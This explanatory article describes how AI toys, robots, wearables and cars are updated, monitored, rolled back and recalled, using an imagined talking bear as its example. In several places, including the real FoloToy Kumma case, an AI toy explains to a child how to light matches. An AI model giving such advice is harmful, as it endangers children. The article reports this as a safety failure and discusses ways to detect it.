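# How consumer AI devices are updated, rolled back and recalled after sale

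## What can change in an AI device after it is sold?

Consumer AI devices are household or personal products in which a trained AI model interprets sensor data, chooses actions, produces speech or controls movement. They include talking toys, smart glasses, home robots, smart speakers, health wearables and cars with automated driving functions. Most stay connected to the internet after sale, and the maker, or another company whose software the maker uses, can change their behaviour remotely. Companies usually do this through an over-the-air update, which sends new software, settings or model files to the device over a network. Some changes require no update to the device because the software being changed runs on a server.

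Product safety practice developed around goods that change little after they leave the factory. Pendley (2026), a trial lawyer, writes in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that product liability cases frequently involve working out what condition a product was in when it left the manufacturer's control. She notes that the manufacturer of a connected toy may keep considerable control over it for years after the sale.

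A product labelled "AI" may not belong to this class. Curio, a California toy maker, sorts robot toys by how much of their behaviour comes from a trained model and how much from fixed rules. It ranks companion robots as the most reliant on trained models, because open-ended conversation requires a language model and many of these robots also have a trained system for recognising faces or emotions. Curio sells conversational toys and so has an interest in that ranking, but the distinction between models and rules is useful. A fixed rule gives the same result until somebody edits it, whereas a language model can answer the same question differently when nobody has changed anything. An odd reply is therefore weak evidence that the software has been updated.

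One example of a consumer AI device is a talking plush bear that a family might buy for a five-year-old in late November 2026. The American non-profit Common Sense Media, in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), defines such AI toys as physical products with a voice chatbot and an internet connection. The bear contains a microphone, a speaker, a battery and a small chip with Wi-Fi. When the child speaks, the chip sends the audio to a server, where one model turns it into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech model turns the reply into the bear's voice. Curio describes its own toys similarly and says they would be ordinary plush without Wi-Fi.

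### The layers of the device

Firmware is the software stored in a device that makes its hardware work. In the bear, it runs the microphone, manages the battery and determines which server receives the audio. The maker controls the firmware, which usually includes code from the chip's supplier. During an update, the owner may see a blinking light or a restart, or nothing if the bear installs it overnight.

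Larger devices also have an operating system, the software that manages memory, security and the other programs. Smart glasses and cars have a distinct operating system, but in a cheap toy it is hard to separate from the firmware. The company that writes the operating system often shares control of it with the device maker that adapts it. Owners are more likely to notice a change to the operating system, because a new version tends to come with a version number and a request to restart.

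An on-device model is an AI model stored and run on the product itself. Phones offer the clearest documented case. Google's *About Android AICore* describes a service that runs Gemini Nano, a small language model, on the phone's own processor for tasks such as summarising recordings and detecting scam messages. Google replaces the model in the background. The document tells owners to expect a temporary rise in storage use, because the phone keeps both the old and new versions for up to three days in case the new one fails. A home robot updated in the same way could become worse at recognising the family's dog overnight, with no on-screen explanation.

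The imagined bear has no room for a model of that size, so it depends on a server-run model, which runs in a data centre and answers the device over the internet. Real products work this way too. *AI teddy bears*, a buyer's account on the web forum LessWrong, describes a bear called Witpaw from the brand Ebloma. The bear had no processor capable of running a language model, and the buyer reports talking through it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

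The device maker shares control over this layer with the company that provides its model. The provider decides which models exist and for how long, and the device maker chooses among them. For example, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o on 14 January 2027 and recommends a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, in its place. It announced this on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months. Specialised variants get at least three months, preview models can get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI emails the notice to customers who actively use the model. For a toy, that customer is the maker or one of its suppliers, so the family that owns the toy doesn't get the email.

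Besides the language model, the bear uses one model to produce its voice and another to transcribe the child's words. If its maker also uses OpenAI's older speech products, the voice model becomes unavailable on 6 January and the transcription model on 26 February. Every model behind the conversation could therefore be replaced within about three months of purchase without changing anything inside the bear. The parents would probably notice a new voice, but they would have much more trouble noticing that the new language model handles a question about medicines differently.

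OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the outputs before switching, but each toy maker decides whether to do so. The model can also change without any decision by the maker. Google Cloud's *Model versions*, in documentation from the period of Gemini 2.0, described an "auto-updated alias", a general name that a developer's software can use to request a model. Google directs the request to the latest stable version, so the product starts using a new version with no change to its code. According to Google Cloud, a request that names a retired version typically returns an error. When that happens, the toy stops talking unless the maker has prepared a substitute.

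Some makers avoid part of this dependence. Miko, an Indian company that sells a small robot for children, told reporters that it uses its own conversational model instead of a general system such as ChatGPT (NewsNation, *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*). A developer can also download an open model and run it on its own servers, which lets it keep the same version for as long as it wants. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes ToyTalk, a research system for talking toys that runs a small model from Meta this way.

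The layer above the model consists of system instructions and filters. Engineers call these guardrails, a term that also covers training meant to stop a model from giving harmful output. The appendix to *If My Toy Could Talk* gives an unusually exact account of how ToyTalk assembles its instructions. Before the model sees the child's message, ToyTalk puts together, in order, an administrative directive, a safety directive, a character profile, lesson material, guidance on tools, settings for personality and behaviour, and rules on the format of the answer. The model also receives the twelve most recent messages and a running summary of the earlier conversation.

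An edit to any of these parts changes what the toy says without changing the model or the device. If the bear's maker deletes the sentence that forbids talk of matches, the deletion can affect every bear at its next conversation. The running summary gives each bear its own history, so two bears with identical software may answer differently because their children have told them different things. The owner sees none of this text unless the maker displays it, and another company may hold it instead of the maker. Tuya, a Chinese supplier of platforms for smart devices, advertises that toy brands can set a toy's personality, memory and behaviour patterns on its platform without training a model.

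The connected app on a parent's phone is the most visible layer. The maker or its platform supplier writes it, the phone's app store delivers new versions, and parents can see when a menu moves or a setting disappears. However, the app can record a parent's choice without the rest of the system carrying it out. Witpaw's app let the buyer edit the bear's system instructions, but the edit had no effect on the bear. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tests toys every year, found a toy in 2026 that took photographs even though the setting meant to prevent this was on.

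In most of these layers, the owner has no dependable way to notice a change. In ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*, Teresa Murray of PIRG says that people know at once when a toy breaks, but not necessarily when a chatbot talks to their child in a way they would object to.

### Who can act

The device maker puts its name on the bear and normally makes the final decisions about its model, instructions and updates, but it may have built little of the product. Component suppliers provide chips, speech software or, in Tuya's case, a package that runs from hardware design to market launch. Wolf Theiss' *Software, digital products and AI* explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software developers and AI providers as manufacturers of components. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026,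 so it does not cover the bear, which went on the market a few weeks earlier.

Upstream model providers, unlike chip suppliers, can cut off a product that is already in use. OpenAI suspended the toy maker FoloToy in November 2025 and said that its rules bind every developer who uses its models, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). However, Futurism reports that PIRG believes leading AI companies do little to police paying developers, so toys for children can run on models intended for adults. The Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) makes a related complaint in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and children's online privacy, pointing out that OpenAI itself says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13.

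Giella reports that Amazon requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys and to meet extra safety and privacy requirements, while Walmart says it blocks AI-powered or internet-connected toys for children that lack its certification. These checks can only cover the version of a toy that exists when they are done. Pendley argues that when a toy's AI provider or filters change, the manufacturer should pay for a new safety evaluation before the change reaches children.

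Regulators can set conditions for sale, investigate, and in some cases order a maker to act. Owners can change settings, postpone some updates or stop using the device. They also supply much of the data that everyone else relies on, often without knowing who receives it. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Giella that a toy's recordings may go to the toy maker, probably to the AI company behind the toy, and possibly to other companies after that.

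### What the common terms mean

A patch is a change to software that removes a particular fault and leaves the rest alone. For example, if an AI toy bear began telling children how to strike a match, the maker might add one instruction or tighten one filter on the server, and the bears would not need to download anything.

Reflashing a device means overwriting its firmware, the software stored in it, either remotely or by cable. This would be the remedy for a fault in the device itself, for instance if a toy bear's microphone kept recording after the child had switched it off. According to OSRTOS, the open-source project OpenToys has a desktop program that writes new firmware directly into a connected toy.

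Rollback means returning a device or service to an earlier version. If the bear's talk of matches started when its maker changed language models, going back to the old model could stop it, but only while that model is still available. For a bear that ran on GPT-4o, the ordinary way to access the model ends on 14 January.

A withdrawal stops further supply but leaves units already sold where they are. Amazon's removal of AI toys in late 2026 was a withdrawal in this everyday sense. It covered brands including Curio, Ebloma and Miko, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. Miko says PIRG's 2026 report had found its platform's guardrails the most consistent, so a shop can evidently withdraw a whole category without finding a fault in each product. New state laws also restrict supply. California's four-year ban on making and selling certain chatbot toys for children under 16 starts on 1 January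 2027, and New York's five-year ban on such toys for children aged 12 and under starts on 22 February. Firms that break the New York ban face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation (Cluley, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*).

A recall is a formal action for products that consumers already have, though legal definitions vary. The remedy can be a refund or a repair, and for a car the repair may be just a software patch sent over the air. Pendley thinks the debate on toys has neglected the difference between withdrawing a product from sale and recalling it, which matters because delisting a bear does not help a child who already has one. The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 asked that existing customers be notified and offered refunds. Both companies have purchase records that would let them contact many of those customers.

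The authority that can demand such a step depends on the product. In the EU, national authorities enforce rules that mostly apply across the Union. In the US, a different federal agency is responsible for each broad type of product. The table lists the main safety regime for each device and omits privacy, cybersecurity and AI law.

| Device | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Talking toy | Toy Safety Directive, which the Toy Safety Regulation replaces from August 2030 | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) |
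| Smart glasses | Radio Equipment Directive and General Product Safety Regulation | CPSC |
| Home robot | Radio Equipment Directive or machinery rules, depending on the robot, and General Product Safety Regulation | CPSC |
| Health wearable | Medical Device Regulation if it has a medical purpose; otherwise mainly the General Product Safety Regulation | Food and Drug Administration if it is a medical device; otherwise CPSC |
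| Car | Vehicle type-approval rules, under national approval authorities | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration |

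## How do makers find out that a sold device is misbehaving?

Most ways of noticing faults were first used on products that break visibly. The most direct is telemetry, the data a device sends to its maker about its own operation. A talking bear might send its battery level, firmware version, network errors and the time each reply took. If a program stops unexpectedly, the device can also send a crash log, a record of what the software was doing when it stopped. Engineers can count crashes across thousands of units and often trace a sudden rise to one firmware version. But a wrong answer from a model produces no crash log, because the software ran as designed.

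For a device with a server-run model, the maker or its supplier may also keep conversation logs, which store the text or audio of exchanges between the user and the device. The logs contain any wrong answers, but staff cannot read them all, and a person or a program still has to recognise an answer as wrong. Cars have event data recorders, which save a few seconds of speed and braking data around a crash. Those data show how the car moved, but usually not how its perception model classified the object ahead, and a near miss may not trigger the recorder.

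Makers receive complaints only when an owner notices the fault, connects it to the product and reports it. Returns provide even less detail, since a shop may record a returned toy simply as unwanted. Security researchers report weaknesses that an attacker could use, such as a server that provides recordings without a password, but they have little reason to check whether a toy gives sound advice. Consumer groups check the advice, but each test covers only a few units and one version of the software.

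### Why a model fault looks like normal operation

To measure a model's accuracy, engineers need labels, meaning the correct answers for a set of inputs. They have labels in the laboratory but mostly lack them after sale, because users do not label their data, as *Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) points out for models on phones. If a home robot mistakes the dog for a cushion, its telemetry shows a working camera, a prompt answer from the model and normal movement, and only someone who can see the dog knows that the answer was wrong.

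Accuracy can also fall while the model stays the same because of drift, the movement of real-world inputs away from the training data. Hao and colleagues give the examples of bad weather, a faulty microphone, and a driving model trained in the United States but used with Indian street signs. For wearables, the review *From Biosignals to Bedside* lists causes such as degraded sensor contacts, changes in how people wear the device, and updates to firmware or the vendor's algorithms.

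*The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement* (Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues, 2025) used data from 253 people in Canada to compare the exercise their watches recorded in ordinary use in the seven days before and after a software upgrade. Recorded exercise minutes rose by 13% after the upgrade from watchOS 7 to 8, which a wearer would have seen only as a more active week, and fell by 9% after the upgrade from 8 to 9. As a control, the researchers compared the two weeks before each upgrade. They found no change before the upgrade to watchOS 8, but a 10% rise before the upgrade from 6 to 7, which makes the 8% fall after that upgrade harder to attribute to the software. The study had no independent measure of exercise, so it cannot show which version was more accurate.

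### Substitutes for the missing answer

The easiest warning sign to collect is the model's low confidence in its own answer. An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer, and Hao and colleagues' system flags an input when the highest probability is below a threshold, 0.9 by default. The phone sends the result to a server with the time, location and model version, and also uploads 1% of the inputs. Single flags are unreliable, so the server looks for circumstances that many flagged inputs share and then adapts the model to them. On photographs taken from moving cars, this raised accuracy by 15% on average compared with existing methods. However, the researchers replayed stored datasets and did not test the system on a live fleet.

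A model's confidence scores are a poor guide to its performance when it makes mistakes with high confidence. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares performance estimates made without labels against the model's true performance. For one standard set of small images under artificial shifts, estimates from raw confidence scores missed the model's true sensitivity and precision by 40.2 percentage points on average. The best methods reduced the error to 8.5 points, which is still large for a maker trying to detect a five-point drop.

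*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a different approach, which reuses old test results. The maker weights each labelled test example by how common such inputs are now, divided by how common they were in the test, and then recalculates accuracy. Suppose a home robot that distinguishes residents from strangers was tested on pictures of which 90% were taken by day, and was right 98% of the time by day and 80% at night. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%. If half of its pictures are now taken at night, the estimate falls to 89% (0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 80).

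This works only if the correct answer for each picture stays the same. When a lodger moves out, the correct label for their face changes from resident to stranger, but the estimate remains at 89%. Engineers call this change in the correct answer concept drift. Comparing old and new data can also lead to the opposite error, detecting shifts that don't affect performance, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring practice.

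Makers can also learn about bad replies from conversations, because users sometimes object to them. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can detect dissatisfaction from what users type next. It used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such a reply, so flagging messages at random would be right 17.8% of the time. The best program scored 33.2% on a measure that is roughly the share of flags that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser settings, so about two flags in three would be false alarms.

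When users do object, the objection can be very informative. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve replies in 1,000 cases from real conversations. A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the user's objection and in 89% with it. A smaller model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it. These figures are approximate because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's.

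The same experiment is discouraging for makers who want one model to check another. In the real cases that a model fixed only when it saw the objection, a strong judge model preferred the corrected reply 34% to 54% of the time. Models also tend to fail on the same cases. In a separate test on deliberately damaged replies, a model chose the better of two revisions 87.7% of the time when it could repair the original without help, but 72.2% when it had needed feedback. Makers can therefore use disagreement between two models as a warning, but agreement is weak evidence that a reply is safe.

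A toy maker could run a small model to check every reply. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, trained one to imitate a larger model's child-safety scores on a five-point scale. It gave the same score 80% of the time and came within one point 96% of the time. They did not calibrate the larger model's scores directly against human experts' scores, so these figures measure how well the small model imitates the larger one more than how well it judges safety.

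Human reviewers can supply real labels, but only for a sample. *MonitrLLM* (2026), an account of a community-run system for evaluating language models, reports failures in 45 of 194 conversations. Users rated the failed conversations 3.02 on average, against 4.54 for the rest. In 11 of the 45, the user was unhappy but neither the transcript nor the user's notes showed why.

Random sampling is also badly suited to rare faults. If reviewers read 1% of conversations, a fault has to occur in 69 conversations before they have an even chance of reading one of them. Makers can direct reviewers to conversations flagged by software, but then the reviewers see only the kinds of fault the software can detect.

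### What the maker may collect

All of these methods need data from the home. When the model runs on the device, the maker receives no conversation or picture unless the device uploads it, and uploading removes much of the privacy that on-device processing offers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits a company to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A maker can cite safety monitoring as a purpose, but that would not justify keeping every recording indefinitely.

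American law is strictest about children under 13. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires a parent's verifiable consent before a company collects their personal information online. Armstrong's *Hey toy* describes older guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on voice commands. The agency would not act against a company for recording a child's voice without prior consent if the company used the recording only in place of typed words and then deleted it. A maker that deletes the audio cannot later check whether the toy misheard the child.

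The FTC has since amended its COPPA rule. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids' Privacy Update* reports that the definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers and that companies must have a retention policy for children's data. Using monitoring software can itself break the law. The FTC brought a case against Apitor, a Chinese maker of robot toys, alleging that another company's software kit in Apitor's app let that company collect children's location data. Developers use such kits for functions like notifications and usage tracking.

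These limits protect children from a real risk, which is harder to judge because sellers of AI toys disclose little about what they collect, how long they keep it and how they use it, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand. Makers must choose between deleting conversations quickly and keeping them long enough to investigate a complaint that arrives a month later.

### Injury records

Regulators collect their own evidence, and makers must report some events to them. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them. None of the reports included the event's location, and 32% lacked its date.

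The categories fit AI badly too, because a model that performs worse on patients unlike those in its training data has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. Babic and colleagues also warn against treating the most-reported products as the worst, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of AI devices had reported adverse events while 5.8% had recalls, so at least some recalls must have begun with information other than adverse event reports.

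For toys and most household devices, the equivalent is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) uses to estimate product injuries nationwide. Staff read emergency-room records and code each injury by hand, which still produces tens of thousands of errors a year, according to Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026). The CPSC (2026) says NEISS covered roughly 70 of more than 5,000 emergency departments and had no hospitals in 14 states.

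NEISS-R, the replacement for NEISS, is due by early 2027. It will use 100 hospitals and raise the number of records from about 400,000 to roughly 2 million a year, according to Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026). Under the plan, a contractor called KONZA Health receives and filters electronic health records, then passes the relevant data to the CPSC, whose staff will use AI to help analyse them. A staff strategy that the CPSC signed in August 2026 mentions existing models that classify products and fill in missing data, and plans to extend them to health records, but it contains no accuracy figures. The agency also intends to look for injury trends in social media and online reviews, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *CPSC Signals Shift to AI Driven Product Safety Oversight* (2025).

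The main dispute is about identifiable data. *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* (Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir, 2026) describes emails in which a CPSC official insisted that hospitals send the contractor identifiable information on all emergency patients. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) objects that the old system worked without names, and that follow-up investigations, which would need names, make up less than 1% of cases. The CPSC says the new system will collect only the minimum necessary and has confirmed that hospitals may decline to take part.

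More records should help the agency find an overheating battery sooner. They will help less with a model's behaviour, because an emergency-room note describes the injury and perhaps the product, but rarely the software version or what a toy said.

### A dangerous answer in the twentieth minute

Suppose the imagined bear is telling a five-year-old a story about camping. Twenty minutes in, the child asks how the campers lit their fire, and the bear explains how to strike a match. The parents are in another room.

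The telemetry shows a long session with normal reply times and no errors, which a product team might count as a success. The safety filter let the answer through, so it recorded no alarm. If the maker runs a second model to check answers later, that model could catch this one, but it may need the earlier conversation to detect that a young child is asking. A checker given only the latest messages and a summary, as ToyTalk's model is, could miss an earlier clue.

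Testing before sale might not have reached this point either. Arif and colleagues simulated children's conversations of five questions and five answers. The quality of some models' replies fell by up to 0.959 points on a five-point scale as the conversation went on, mainly because the models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support rather than more harmful content. The experiment supports testing long conversations, but it does not show how often a toy would explain matches after twenty minutes.

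Software that searches for children's corrections could miss a dangerous answer, such as one about matches, because a child is unlikely to object to an answer that interests them. It could also flag harmless teasing, since children contradict toys for reasons unrelated to faults. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, 19 of 68 children told the toy at least one false statement, some of them to see whether the toy would accept it. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) describes a child who teased a toy by insisting that he was in college and it was in pre-K, and who corrected the toy each time it misunderstood.

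A reviewer who reads 1% of conversations will probably miss this one. The model provider might detect it, but if its customer is a platform supplier, that supplier would have to pass the warning to the toy brand. Otherwise, the maker has to rely on the parents, who may complain to the shop, the platform or the maker if the child repeats the advice at dinner. If they ask the bear the same question to check, it may refuse to answer because the camping story is no longer part of the conversation. By the time an engineer looks for the original exchange, the maker may have deleted it under its retention policy.

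A hospital will have no record of an AI toy bear encouraging a child to play with matches unless someone gets hurt. If the child is burned, the record may list matches as the product and leave out the bear.

Public AI incident databases come last in this chain because they rely largely on events that somebody has already published. The OECD entry *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* covers FoloToy's Kumma bear, which explained how to light matches. Its AI-generated summary describes the toy as having instructed children, although testers from PIRG obtained the answers. The entry could alert other makers that use the same model, but it came after FoloToy had suspended sales.

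## How does a new version reach a device, and what makes it reversible?

How a maker fixes a confirmed fault depends on where the fault is. Engineers can change software on the server to correct the talking bear's advice about matches. For a firmware fault, such as a microphone that will not switch off, the maker has to send a corrected file to every bear, then replace software that is in use without leaving any bear unable to start.

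The public specifications describe much the same sequence for different kinds of device. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has a working group called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) that covers small devices such as the bear. The Update Framework is a general design for protecting update systems from attackers, and Uptane is a standard for securing updates to cars. The Android Open Source Project publishes Android's code and technical documentation. SUIT's main file format is not yet a finished standard. The IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* lists version 37, from June 2026, in the publication queue, where it must wait for another document it refers to.

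### From build to confirmation

Engineers first build the new version by turning source code into a firmware image, the file that the device will store and run. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) notes that on small devices one developer often compiles all the software into a single image. The maker can send the whole image or a differential update, which contains only the changes. A differential update is smaller but works only on devices that already have the right earlier version.

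Next, the maker calculates a digest of the image, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file. The digest goes into a manifest, a small file that also states which devices the image is for, where to download it and how to install it. The maker signs the manifest with a private key, and each device checks the signature with a matching public key that it already holds. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, points out that a firmware update is by definition remote code execution, since somebody elsewhere decides what the device runs. The device has few defences against an attacker who takes over the company it trusts.

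The Update Framework limits that damage by dividing the signing between several roles. The root role lists the keys that the other roles may use. The targets role signs the list of files that devices may install, the snapshot role signs a record of which lists are current, and the timestamp role regularly signs a statement identifying the newest snapshot. A role can require signatures from several keys, so that one stolen key is not enough to sign for it. The timestamp key has to stay on a connected machine, but a thief who has only that key can do little harm. Regular timestamps also expose a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps sending a device old information to stop it from detecting that a fix exists.

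Cars need more than this because each one contains many small computers, called electronic control units, and two cars may need different combinations of software. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), makers using earlier systems had to choose between tailoring updates to each car and resisting a break-in at the server. Uptane uses two repositories. The image repository uses offline keys and describes every update available for every unit. The director repository uses online keys and selects the updates for a particular car. A unit that performs full verification compares the two repositories, so an intruder who controls only the director cannot add their own software. Version 1.1.0 of the Uptane standard requires full verification by a car's primary units and at least partial verification by any other unit that receives updates over the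 air.

A device learns of an update either by asking a server at intervals or by receiving a message. In *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), the device then verifies the manifest's signature, checks that the update applies to it, downloads the image, installs it and verifies the result, in that order. Some applications also require the device to validate the image before installing it.

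The compatibility check uses identifiers for the vendor and the class of device instead of product names. A class can depend on the hardware revision, the version of the startup software or even the batch of chips. This matters when a toy keeps its name while the factory changes its parts, because validly signed firmware for the wrong revision can still stop the toy from working.

Power can fail at any point during installation, so a device must be able to resume or repeat it. The device then restarts into its bootloader, the small program that runs first and chooses which firmware to start. The bootloader checks the firmware image again, since somebody could have altered it after the download. Makers generally avoid updating the bootloader, because a failed update could leave the device with no means of repair.

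The new version then has to pass a health check before the device accepts it as working. Finally, the device reports its version to the maker, which can see how many bears have the correction and how many still need it.

### Two slots and the automatic return

The safest way to install a new version is to keep the old one until the new one has started. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* explains how to do this with two sets of storage areas, slot A and slot B.

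Suppose a home robot is running from slot A. A background program marks slot A as successful, so the robot has a version to return to, and marks slot B as unbootable because its contents are about to change. The program writes the new version into slot B while the robot continues to work, then reads the whole slot back and checks it against the expected digest. If they match, the program makes slot B active, so the robot will start from it next time.

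After the restart, slot B is active but not yet marked as successful. If the new version starts properly and passes its checks, the robot marks the slot as successful. If several attempts fail, the bootloader marks slot B as unbootable and starts the robot from slot A again. The owner may never find out, because Google's update program typically does not tell users when their device has fallen back to the old version.

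This health check confirms only that the stored system is intact and that the device starts. It does not test the microphone or whether the model can still recognize the dog. A robot that now mistakes the dog for a cushion would pass, as would a toy bear that explains how to use matches. At the beginning of an update, Android even marks the current slot as successful while the user interface is crashing repeatedly, because another update could still fix the problem. Makers can add their own tests, but a failed test can trigger a return to the old version only while that version is still on the device.

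Two full copies also take up a lot of storage. In Android's figures for a Pixel phone, the two slots occupy 9 GB, compared with 4.5 GB for one. The Android Open Source Project's *Virtual A/B overview* describes the method Android now mainly uses, which duplicates only the parts the bootloader needs. The device writes the other changes to a temporary snapshot and returns to the old version if the new one fails to start. With compression, the phone needs 6.6 GB during the update and frees the extra space afterwards.

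Keeping only one full copy of the system saves space but shortens the time in which the device can return to the old version. Once the new version has started, the device merges the changes into that copy, replacing the old version. In the Android Open Source Project, this merge starts when the device has finished booting, and the code does not allow a completed update to be cancelled. The device can therefore lose the ability to return automatically soon after the first restart, while a fault in the model's behaviour may not be noticed for weeks.

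A cheap bear may not have room for either arrangement. Moran gives two ways to recover from invalid firmware: the bootloader selects another valid image, or it obtains a new one. The first requires space for both the old and new images. A cheaper design includes a recovery image that only performs updates. This can restore a bear that no longer starts, but the maker has to supply a working version for it to download.

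### Why a device refuses an older version

Suppose version 7 of the bear's firmware has a flaw that lets a neighbour listen through the microphone, and version 8 removes it. The maker's signature on version 7 is still valid, so without further protection an attacker could send version 7 to an updated bear and then exploit the flaw. In their information model, Moran and colleagues therefore require every manifest to have a sequence number that only increases from one manifest to the next, and devices must reject any manifest whose number is lower than the one they have stored.

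The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes a similar danger, in which an attacker with temporary control of a device installs an older, less secure version to make that control permanent. To prevent this, the device records the most recent version in tamper-evident storage and will not start anything older. The compatibility rules in the project's *Device Integrity* require this anti-rollback protection.

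Android checks an image's rollback indexes, numbers that engineers raise as they fix security flaws. A device accepts the image only if each index is at least as high as the corresponding number stored on the device. In an example from the Android Open Source Project, slot A has the indexes 42 and 101, and slot B has 43 and 103. A device that has stored 42 and 101 can start from either slot. Once it stores 43 and 103, it can start only from slot B, even though the older software in slot A is undamaged.

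When the device raises the stored numbers therefore matters as much as having a second slot. The Android Open Source Project's code for Android Things, a former version of Android for connected devices, raises them only after the device has marked the slot as successful. The device can therefore still return to the previous version if the new one never starts properly, but it may be locked out of the previous version if the new one starts and then develops a fault.

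Blocking older versions creates a conflict when the old version behaves better. Suppose version 8 removes the eavesdropping flaw but also causes the bear to keep recording after the child switches it off. The bear will refuse version 7, but the maker could release the same code with a new signature as version 9, which the bear would accept because the number is higher. This would stop the unwanted recording but bring back the eavesdropping flaw, which attackers may know about.

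A forward fix is usually better than returning to version 7. The maker combines the working microphone code from version 7 with the security correction from version 8 and releases the result as version 9. Engineers need time to build and test it, and meanwhile every bear keeps recording. If an attacker has to be near the house to use the old security flaw, temporarily returning to version 7 might do less harm than leaving the recording fault in place. If anyone on the internet can use the flaw, the maker would do better to tell parents to switch the bear off until version 9 is ready.

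Makers can avoid some of these conflicts by releasing security fixes separately from new models and features. If an update changes only a model, engineers have no security reason to raise the rollback index, and devices can still accept the earlier version.

Hardware can make a device's refusal of older versions permanent. Some chips record the minimum version in fuses, tiny parts that the device can alter only once. Copperhead's *verified boot* explains that raising the version in the fuses is irreversible, and that vendors who want more flexibility can use rewritable protected memory for some components.

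Version checks can also block a genuine fix. In a fast-forward attack, an intruder raises the version numbers so far that devices treat the maker's later updates as old. Under The Update Framework, the maker recovers by replacing the affected keys, after which devices delete the version information they had trusted.

### Other obstacles to going back

Even when a device accepts an old version, that version may be unable to read the user's data. For example, an update might convert a home robot's map of the house into a format that the old version cannot read. Android reduces this risk by checking the new system before starting services that could make irreversible changes, but this check only helps when the new version first starts running. To allow a rollback after that, the maker has to save a copy of the old data or write a program that converts the new data back. Restoring a saved copy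 would erase any rooms the family had added to the map since the update.

AI models cause a less obvious form of this problem. A face-recognition model turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists. Lists from different models generally cannot be compared, so the robot may have to relearn the faces in its household after an update, and again after a rollback. It could recalculate the lists from the original photographs, but a maker that wants to protect privacy has good reason to delete those.

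Server-run features depend on software outside the device. If the maker has changed the audio format its server accepts, a device running older firmware may be unable to hold a conversation. Restoring the old firmware and instructions also won't bring back the bear's old behaviour if the upstream model is no longer available, as will soon be the case with GPT-4o.

The parts also have to match. The Update Framework protects against mix-and-match attacks, in which an attacker gives a device information from versions that never existed together. A maker can create a similar mismatch by accident if it restores only one layer. For example, instructions written for a new language model may work badly with the old one. A dependable rollback therefore needs a record of which firmware, model, instructions, filters and app the maker tested together, and a way to restore them all.

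Owners usually have little say over updates or rollbacks. Moran expects small connected devices to update automatically, because many have no screen and nobody is available to approve each change. But in the information model, Moran and colleagues treat a change in behaviour without the owner's approval as a security threat. They describe an update that removes a feature an owner has used to build a safety-critical system, which the manufacturer may not know about. A family that relies on a robot to notice when a grandparent falls could lose that feature in an update, and the protection that keeps attackers from installing old firmware would also stop the family from going back to the earlier version.

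### How much a staged rollout can detect

Because rolling back an update is uncertain, makers try to find faults before it reaches everyone. In a staged rollout, they release the update to a small share of devices, look for problems and then widen the release. Uptane's director can select updates for individual cars. For smaller devices, *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) proposes additions to the manifest that give makers and operators more precise control over distribution and installation.

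The number of devices in the first stage limits what the maker can learn from it. Let p be the probability that the update causes a certain fault on one device, and n the number of devices in the stage. Each device avoids the fault with probability 1 − p. If the faults are independent, all n devices avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault affects 1 device in 10,000 and the first stage of a rollout reaches 20,000 devices, the chance that at least one of them has the fault is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. On average, two devices would be affected.

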